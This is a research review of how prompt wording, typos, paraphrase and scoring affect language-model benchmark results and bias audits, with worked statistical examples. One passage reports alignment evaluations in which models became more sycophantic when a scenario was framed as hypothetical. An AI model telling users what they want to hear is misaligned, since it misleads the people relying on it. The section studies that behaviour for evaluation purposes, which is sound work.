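Changing the words or syntax of the question itself takes more care. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms. They instructed it to keep technical terms and list every substitution. To vary the syntax, they used a parser (a program that identifies the subject, object and other parts of a sentence) to work out which changes were possible. For example, turning an active sentence into a passive one requires a subject and a direct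 object. The software then picked a possible change at random, and Llama rewrote the sentence.

Paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to answer than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this is because such paraphrases standardise the language, or because models do better on text written by a model. Either effect would hide some of a model's sensitivity to the wordings that real users choose.

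### Checking that the meaning survives

Romanou and colleagues count a variant as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the variant keeps all the information needed to reach it. A clumsy or misspelt question qualifies if a reader could still answer it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 variants of the four riskiest kinds: typos, deleted minor words, merged words and split words. It flagged 5 (0.2%) as failures. These involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic of the question.

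The true failure rate may be higher. Three people checked a smaller sample of the same kinds of variant, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of cases. GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, so in most of the other 6% the people probably saw one and GPT-5 did not.

The researchers also converted each original and variant into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found an average similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. This is weaker evidence, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing the score.

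A definition based on the correct answer doesn't work for opinion questions, which don't have one. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) therefore had people validate the paraphrases. They asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only yes, no or neither as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording.

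Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their variants, and one of their examples suggests they needed one. It is a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of his theory, but the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes a wrong option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but would have to recognise the theory without its name.

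Faulty variants make a model look more sensitive than it is. If a share *f* of the variants are faulty, and the model's accuracy on those questions falls from *a* to *g*, the overall score drops by

*f* × (*a* − *g*)

Suppose a model answers 85% of the original four-option questions correctly, but 6% of the reworded variants are so damaged that it can only guess. Its score falls by 3.6 points (0.06 × (0.85 − 0.25)) even if the model is not sensitive to wording.

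### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a tester puts *n* questions to a model under *K* different prompts. The flip rate between two of the prompts is

*F* = (number of questions with different answers)/*n*

With more than two prompts, a tester can average this rate over all pairs of prompts, or count the questions on which any prompt gave a different result. That count rises with the number of prompts even if wording has no effect. For example, if a model gets a question right 95% of the time, twelve independent runs will all be right only 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

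When there is an answer key, the tester can also compare scores, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that under a new wording, 8 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. Correctness has flipped on 14% of the questions, while the score has fallen by only 2 points. McNemar's test, a standard paired comparison, checks whether the two kinds of change are equally common. If *b* answers get worse and *c* get better, it calculates

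(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

The result here is 0.29, well below the 3.84 it must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions it would be 29, so even a 2-point drop can be highly significant on a very large test.

The spread is the difference between the best and worst scores:

*S* = max(*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ) − min(*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ)

where *Aⱼ* is the score under prompt *j* and *k* is the number of prompts. The spread is useful to someone who wants to know how badly an unlucky choice of prompt could turn out, but it is very vulnerable to noise. Suppose identical runs of a 200-question test disagree on 18% of the questions. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from run-to-run variation alone. The best and worst of 12 such scores will typically be about 7 points apart, and the best and worst of 100 about 11, even if the wording makes no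 difference.

The mean and variance over a sample of prompts are less dependent on extreme scores:

μ = (*A*₁ + … + *A*ₖ)/*k*

σ² = [(*A*₁ − μ)² + … + (*Aₖ* − μ)²]/*k*

The mean estimates how well the model does under a typical wording, and σ estimates how far the score for a single wording is likely to be from the mean.

Finally, a tester can split the variance of right and wrong answers between question difficulty and prompt wording. Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 or 0 and write

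Var(*Y*) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

Miller and Wang separate data noise from prediction noise in the same way, but they use repeated runs instead of different wordings. Suppose a model answers three questions under four wordings each. It gets the first right every time, the second right twice and the third wrong every time. The questions' average scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which have a variance of 0.167. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.083. The total variance is 0.25, and a third of it comes from within the questions, a share the researchers call brittleness.

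High brittleness doesn't always mean that wording has a large effect. If a model gets 98% of questions right under every wording but misses a different 2% each time, its brittleness is close to 100%, because no question is consistently harder than any other. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their measure also includes any run-to-run variation, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

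### From the worst prompt to a sample of prompts

Early research measured how much a prompt's format or wording could change scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which estimates the spread of scores across plausible prompt formats. They varied features such as capitals, spacing and option numbering. Kostić and colleagues summarise the result as a significant spread on multiple-choice and classification tasks, regardless of model size. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, showed on a large scale that paraphrasing a task's instructions could change which of two models scored higher. They called for tests to use many prompts instead of one. Both studies predate current models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

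Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, worked out how many prompts such a test needs. They treat the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the meaning-preserving variants that the tester could have used. The sample is large enough if its mean and variance are both likely to be close to the values for the full set:

P(|sample value − full value| > ε) < δ

They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, which means the estimated mean score should be within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time. Nobody can run every possible variant, so they run one fairly cheap model on 100 prompts and treat those as the full set. They then draw smaller samples from the 100 to find the smallest size that meets this condition.

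If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the number of prompts needed to estimate the mean is about (1.645σ/ε)². With ε set to 1 point, a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts would require about 24 prompts, and a standard deviation of half a point would require only one. *ReliableEval* tends to give a slightly lower number because it samples from only 100 prompts, and the sample's mean must approach the mean of those 100 as the sample grows.

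Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of questions. The models' ranges of scores often overlapped, so a tester could have favoured a particular model by choosing the right prompt. The number of prompts needed differed between models and between tests. The method assumes that every variant is equally likely, although real users rarely put five quotation marks around a question. Adding many unusual formats to the list will give a larger variance for the same model.

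### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight (downloadable) models from the Llama and Qwen families. Newer models have since replaced the two commercial ones. The table shows how many points five of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. For each test, the researchers used the variant of each kind that lowered the score most.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
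|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Choosing the most harmful variant somewhat exaggerates every figure, for the same reason that noise inflates the spread, but the kinds of variant still differ clearly. Every model lost several points when words were damaged, while only GPT-5 lost more than about a point when the prompt was paraphrased. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may not apply to how most people use it.

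Faulty variants could explain part of the loss in the first column, given the doubts about the meaning check. The large number of typos also matters. In tests on two of the larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers increased the number of typos.

Reasoning step by step before answering helped only a little. Under three of the most harmful word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it. Combining two perturbations usually caused larger losses. On one test, Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45% under some pairs.

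Prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. It accounted for over half on two of the tests, MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (very hard science questions). Romanou and colleagues suggest that modern models have already mastered most of the content of these tests, so wording is the main remaining source of variation. That is plausible for MMLU, but for GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, since a model that doesn't know an answer can easily change its guess when the prompt is reworded.

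### Same Meaning, Different Scores

Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of replacing words with synonyms and changing the syntax on 23 models, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. They used MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and AMEGA (answering open questions about clinical cases). The losses in the table are averages over the models. For SQuAD, they are losses in F1, which measures how much the words in the reply overlap with those in the correct answer.

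| Test | Questions | Loss with synonyms | Loss with changed syntax | Agreement of rankings (synonyms / syntax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. Their MMLU result fits that conclusion, but scores may also have fallen because the new words changed the meaning. Replacing "Hierarchy of needs" removes information, while changing a sentence from active to passive does not. In Brittlebench, where GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, seven of the eight models lost less than 1.2 points even with the most harmful paraphrase. The two studies differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Kostić and colleagues also replaced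 words in the answer options, which are often technical terms.

They also found that larger models lost more on MMLU and less on the other two tests. The MMLU result is probably partly a floor effect, because the smallest models scored at or below 25.7%, about what guessing would give, and their scores had little room to fall. Qin and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive, but they measured changes in how combinations of words affect the model's output score. Most of the important combinations were unstable across two templates even when the final answer stayed the same. This instability may help explain why answers change, but it matters little to a user who gets the same answer both times.

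### What happens to rankings

People often use test scores to choose between models, so a drop that affects every model equally would do little harm. In Brittlebench, a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption because it counts any swap, even one between two models with almost equal scores. Romanou and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps. When the prompt contained no worked examples, padding it with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models substantially, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

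Kostić and colleagues used a different measure, Kendall's τ, which is based on the share of model pairs whose order reverses. Their 23 models make 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs reversed, and 0.87 means that about 16 did. The model rankings on MMLU therefore hardly changed, although scores fell the most on that benchmark.

The researchers attribute the less stable rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA to the complexity of the tasks. A simpler explanation is that these tests are smaller. MMLU has almost 16 times as many questions as their SQuAD sample and over 100 times as many as AMEGA, so its scores are less noisy. On the original SQuAD questions, the models ranked eighth to twelfth by F1 were only about one point apart. Neither study reports how often rankings change when the same prompts are run twice, so it is unclear how much of the reordering comes from wording.

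### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scorer?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 templates per test. For the three multiple-choice tests, they first scored the four open models the traditional way, by comparing the log probabilities of the answer options. This method can fail when a template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", because the model's next token is then unlikely to be an option's label. They then let the models write out their answers and used a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each answer matched the correct one.

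Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the rigid scorer, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the model-based scorer, the standard deviation was about half a point. Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four models.

| Test | Rigid scorer | Model-based scorer |
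|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A rule-based scorer can also work well. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rules recognised equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as with the model-based scorer (0.96 for both).

This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can make models look sensitive to wording, but it doesn't rule out real changes in their answers. Hua and colleagues had three people mark answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall scores, so they are less of a concern for someone comparing models than for someone asking a single question.

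The objection still applies in part to the 2026 results. Shimgekar and colleagues, who added a single word to each question, limited the models' replies to one token. When they let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Scoring may not fully explain the difference, since a free reply also gives the model room to reason. But their main figures are clearly weak evidence about ordinary use.

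Kostić and colleagues scored SQuAD in three ways, which allows a direct check. Synonyms lowered the average score by 4.2 points on exact match, 3.4 on F1, and 1.8 on a measure of similar meaning. These scales aren't equivalent, because wrong answers can still get a high similarity score. The weakest model, for example, scored 20.8 on exact match and 61.2 on similarity. Still, the smaller loss under looser scoring is what Hua and colleagues would predict. On AMEGA, where a model does the scoring, synonyms lowered scores by 2.5% of the maximum, and the loss was significant for 9 of the 23 models.

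Rigid scoring is a less likely explanation for the large loss on MMLU, since the original and reworded questions asked for answers in the same form. The doubt there is whether the rewording changed what the questions meant. Rigid scoring could affect Brittlebench more, because it asks for the letter of the answer, and odd padding could cause a small model to reply in some other form. That would fit the results for padding, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by less than one. The losses from typos are harder to explain this way, because they were similar in weak and strong models.

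Hua and colleagues changed only the templates, so their results can't rule out sensitivity to changes in the question itself. Together, the studies suggest that current models handle most template changes and sensible paraphrases when the scorer is flexible. Damaged or unfamiliar words probably lower accuracy, but by how much is uncertain.

### Rewording tests of honesty and sycophancy

Most of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. Alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often depend on a few carefully written scenarios, and fewer people have studied how wording affects them. Participants in a five-day training project in 2026 tried 26 variations on prompts from three such evaluations, which tested for honesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested 14 models, running each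 original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and used other models to score the responses.

The effects were mostly inconsistent. A variation that raised one model's score often lowered another's or had no effect in a different evaluation. Deeper changes, such as a new emotional tone, did not reliably matter more than typos, and stronger models were not generally more stable. One exception was that presenting the situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in weaker models, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that relationship. Testing 26 variations in three evaluations gives 78 possible effects, and about four would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the result for hypothetical situations needs to be replicated.

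The participants also tested whether the variations moved the scores, in either direction, further than repeats of the original prompt did. The variations did so for sycophancy in almost every model, which suggests that wording affects this behaviour in ways that differ from model to model. The evidence was weaker for honesty and persuasion, where many scores were already close to 0 or 1, leaving little room for a change to show. The project used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. Repeating those prompts 20 times gives a good estimate of their noise floor, but it can't show whether other scenarios would give the same result.

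## Showing that one particular edit caused the change

Some tests change a prompt's meaning on purpose. In counterfactual prompting, the tester changes only one factor and attributes any change in the output to it. Researchers use this method to look for bias, for example by switching a patient's gender in a medical case. They also use it to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

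In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference, and swapped every gendered word. A small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, so the first result alone doesn't show gender bias.

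### Why one edit makes more than one change

Yang and colleagues point out that a model receives a patient's gender only through words, which a tester can change in many ways, such as replacing "female" with "male" or using a different pronoun or name. Each change also alters things unrelated to gender, such as how common the words are and how the text splits into tokens. The experiments with typos and synonyms showed that such changes affect a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. The change in output after a gender swap therefore combines the effect of gender with the effect of editing the text, and the swap alone can't separate them. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tester should attribute to gender only the change that exceeds what a harmless edit of the same size produces, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

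There is good independent evidence that a factor's measured effect depends on how the prompt conveys it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but shifts for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66 across different kinds of signal. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others.

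Comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase shows whether a model is more sensitive to gender than to wording, not whether it is sensitive to gender at all. Yang and colleagues accept that their method detects only this extra sensitivity. A model that reacted equally to both edits would pass, even if its reactions to gender always put women at a disadvantage. Passing therefore gives little reassurance to a developer who wants diagnoses never to depend on gender.

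### Matching and measuring the harmless edit

To make the control, Yang and colleagues count the tokens that the gender swap inserts, deletes or replaces, as a share of the original. They then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. In one case, a 28-year-old woman's arms ache when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one token out of 58, and so does the paraphrase, which turns a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

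Larger paraphrases change more answers. On one question about patient care, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed rose from 5% to 60%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase that rewrote half the case.

The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues' main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution of answers to the original prompt and *Q* the distribution after an edit, let *M* be their average, ½(*P* + *Q*). Then

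JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers *k*. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The table shows a made-up yes/no question.

| Prompt | Probability of yes | Probability of no | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
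| Gender swapped | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

On this question, the swap moved the model 0.020 further than the paraphrase did. The tester works out this difference for every question and applies a one-sided paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. The test is one-sided because the claim is that the swap has the larger effect. If the differences for 100 questions have an average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.03, then *t* is 0.005/(0.03/√100), or 1.67, which is just significant at the 5% level.

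Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Yang and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the twelve must be significant at about the 0.4% level. A *t* of 1.67 would fall well short of that threshold.

### Shifts that never cross the decision boundary

A tester who records only the model's top answer would see no flips in the table above, even though the gender swap tripled the probability of a "no". An edit counts as a flip only when it moves the probability across the decision boundary, which is 50% for a yes/no question.

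The problem is worst when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B recommended tests or a specialist in 99 of 100 cases, so an edit had almost no answers to flip. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But if an answer's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the top answer changes while the divergence is only 0.007, a third of its value for a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. It makes sense to report the flip rate as well, because it shows what users would notice.

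If the tester samples answers instead, smaller shifts do raise the flip rate, but only by the square of the change in probability, as shown earlier. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Instability Floors* that in tests of clinical software, a flip rate no higher than the noise floor isn't evidence of fairness. They recommend also counting how many decisions change in each direction, for example with McNemar's test, which needs only one answer per case and condition.

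### Which effects exceed a paraphrase

The comparison on MedQA came out differently for a larger model. The *p*-values are one-sided and uncorrected.

| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | *p* for flips | *p* for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 | 0.016 |

The larger model was steadier overall, but changing gender still affected it slightly more than paraphrasing did, a difference equivalent to about 13 of the 919 questions. The 8B model's result in the paper's abstract therefore shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

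Yang and colleagues then returned to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than clinicians'. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B three yes/no questions about each of 100 cases: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as tests. They edited each case in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding expressive language such as "really". They applied five measures to each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, for a total of 120 tests.

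Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant against the matched paraphrase, all for expressive language on the smaller model. The five measures describe the same cases, so the tests aren't independent, and the 5 significant results come from 2 of the 24 combinations. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model. Their effects also didn't exceed that of a much simpler control, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

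Yang and colleagues also tested whether controlling for sampling noise alone would have been enough. They sampled ten answers to every prompt and compared each edit's effect with the variation between runs. This time 14 of the 24 combinations were significant: all 12 with hedges or expressive language, and two with gender swaps on the larger model. Of those 14, 12 were not significant against the paraphrase control. They infer that a tester who controls only for sampling noise will attribute to many edits effects that any rewording would have had.

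The general point seems right, but the figure of 12 probably overstates it. The two comparisons use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is harder to pass, so Yang and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the drop comes from the change of control. Ten of the 12 also involve style edits, which typically changed over half the tokens and are hard to match with a paraphrase. In the sneezing case, the expressive version required 222 token changes to a 58-token text. The closest paraphrase was several times longer than the original and ended by asking whether to "consider this urgent", which the patient had never asked. That added question could itself change the advice on whether she should see a doctor. The controls for the gender edits are much better, since 98% of them matched the intended size.

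### Checking the method on known effects

A method that rarely finds an effect may be insensitive. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in the same way but asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller Llama model and 96% on the larger one, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they kept that question and made the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline (*p* = 0.046).

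The positive control shows only that the method can detect an enormous effect. The simulations are better evidence about moderate effects, and their false alarm rate was about 4%, close to the intended 5%. Another approach is to plant effects of several sizes in real data. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this in a study of whether applicants' names affect models' decisions. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval included zero, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

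Some demographic edits change a model's output more than a neutral edit does. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five models by inserting "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same place in a prompt. The average score on a selection task rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". One neutral word is a weak control, but the gap for "Black" is too large to be explained by inserting a word alone.

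### Testing for a direction

A paraphrase tends to make an answer more likely in some cases and less likely in others, so its effects largely cancel out. Changing the gender in a prompt would mostly shift a biased model's answers in the same direction. Averaging the signed shifts can therefore reveal a bias even if each shift is no larger than a paraphrase's.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had, and took the difference between the raw scores for "professor" and "nurse". This difference is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They then fitted

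Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the log odds after the gender swap minus the log odds after the paraphrase, *d*ᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller one, so making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Both results were far beyond chance.

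A shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% if a model were undecided, but the models rarely were. The log odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit hardly ever changed the answer, and the edit flipped the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flips were no longer significant, but β was still clearly negative. The bias is real, but it would seldom change the answer to a question this easy.

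Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people whose age, race and gender the tester can vary. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log odds of a yes by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. None of 14 such changes had a significant effect when compared with a matched paraphrase. However, these tests compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. Paraphrases could cause equally large shifts in both directions that average out near zero, which would differ clearly from a consistent shift of 1.00. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression is less suited to comparisons with a single reference profile, but this is still the least convincing of their null results because they could have run a paired test on the signed shifts.

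### What a null result can support

Several features of the method make it likely to miss real effects. For example, a faulty paraphrase inflates the baseline that the gender swap's effect must exceed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning.

Their samples are also small. The larger DeepSeek model's divergence on MedQA was significant (*p* = 0.016) with 919 questions. With 100 questions, as in the MedPerturb tests, the same average difference and spread would give a *p* of about 0.24. The lack of a significant gender effect in 100 cases therefore doesn't rule out an effect like the one on MedQA.

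A tester can make a null result more informative by working out how large an effect the data rule out. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, varied the patient's race and sex in medical cases and tested 17 models under 24 configurations. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. They also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference lies within a chosen margin of zero. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, these tests showed that every difference in rated pain was within about a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 10. For decisions to offer an opioid, the margin had to be 16 percentage points to cover every difference. This is good evidence that any bias in the pain ratings is small, but the opioid decisions could still differ enough to matter to patients.

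Calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence also requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which providers of some models, including Claude, don't disclose. The probability of the next token is also little help in judging a long, open-ended reply. In these cases the tester has to sample many answers instead.

When a language model makes the edit, a second rewrite can be used instead of a matched paraphrase. The model tends to tidy the text while changing the intended attribute. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models (models that score replies), therefore rewrites the text again to restore the attribute and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriting model, so the effects of tidying should cancel out on average.

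### Sharing the random draws

A matched paraphrase controls for wording. If the tester also controls how the model samples its tokens, giving both prompts the same random draws can remove much of the sampling noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe the technique. For every possible token *i*, the software draws a random number *u*ᵢ from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

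log *p*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

This selects each token with exactly its probability *p*ᵢ, so it doesn't alter how the model behaves on a single prompt. Suppose yes has a probability of 0.6 and no has 0.4, with logarithms of −0.51 and −0.92. If the draws are 0.2 for yes and 0.5 for no, adding them to the logarithms gives −0.31 and −0.42, and the answer is yes because its total is larger. If an edit lowers the probability of yes to 0.5, the same draws give −0.49 and −0.19, and the answer becomes no. If the edit had left the probabilities unchanged, the answer would still have been yes.

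Sharing the draws makes flips much easier to interpret. In the earlier example, where the probability of one answer fell from 0.9 to 0.7, independent answers differed 34% of the time, and 30 of those 34 percentage points were noise. With shared draws, one-token answers would differ 20% of the time, which equals the change in probability, and repeated runs of an unchanged prompt would never differ.

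The average difference between the conditions stays the same, but its variance falls:

independent variance = shared variance + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when the two conditions tend to be right or wrong on the same draws. In the example it is 0.07, so the variance drops from 0.30 to 0.16 and the tester needs about half as many samples.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues used shared draws to compare different models on the same prompt. They needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were similar, but saved almost nothing when the models were very different. The technique can also compare two prompts on one model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used it on a single model, including to look for bias. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of students' writing, records the draws and replays them with a changed prompt.

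Testers usually share draws by setting the same random seed, as Young and Matthews did. When they gave Ministral 3, a model with 14 billion parameters, an identical prompt with two different seeds, its decisions about strong opioids differed 17% of the time. Changing the patient's stated race or sex changed the decision 8% of the time with the same seed and 19% with different seeds. The fair comparison is between the 19% and the 17%, because both include independent draws. The 8% does not, so comparing it with the 17% would wrongly suggest that identity matters less than noise.

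Reusing the same seed helped much less across their whole panel. The same-seed flip rate was typically 89% of the different-seed rate, and models that reasoned at length before answering showed no benefit. This is probably because once two replies differ by one token, the same random draws are applied to different texts and soon stop producing similar choices. Some providers don't accept a seed.

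Shared draws do not control for the effects of wording, since a harmless synonym can still shift the probabilities and change the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore regard shared draws and matched paraphrases as complementary controls. A tester with full access to a model can run the original, the targeted edit and the matched paraphrase on the same draws, and check whether the targeted edit changes more answers than the paraphrase.

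## Contradictions between answers

To find contradictions, the tester needs a rule about which answers can be true together. Checking whether answers match isn't enough, because two different answers to one question can both be true, and a model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to two opposite questions.

### Relations between answers

The table lists the main rules, where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to event A. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied most of them to forecasts.

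| Relation | What the tester asks | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will A happen? Will A fail to happen? | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Will A happen, in two wordings? | The probabilities are equal |
| Conjunction | Will A happen? Will B? Will both? | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Implication | Will a team win the World Cup? Will it get past the group stage? | P(win) ≤ P(get past the group stage) |
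| Partition | Will A happen? Will B? Will C? (Exactly one must.) | P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 |
| Conditional probability | Will A happen? If so, will B? Will both? | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Monotonicity | How many people will have climbed Everest by 2032? By 2036? | The number can't fall |
| Transitivity | A or B? B or C? A or C? | A model that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C |
| Producing and judging | Write a funnier version of this sentence. Is it funnier? | Yes |

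Preferences can be inconsistent even though they are neither true nor false. A cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) can't come from a single ranking, and someone could exploit it by repeatedly charging the model a small fee to swap what it has for something it prefers. Cycles can also arise by chance. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 80%. Its usual choices form a consistent ranking, but asking about each pair once will produce a cycle 17% of the time. A tester should therefore ask about each pair many times and look for cycles among the majority choices.

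There is little evidence on how often current models violate transitivity. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a test by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of four standard conditions for rational choice, including transitivity, and fewer violations in models that reasoned for longer. It also cites an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and almost never made conflicting choices, but using only two goods and a limited number of budgets leaves few opportunities for conflict.

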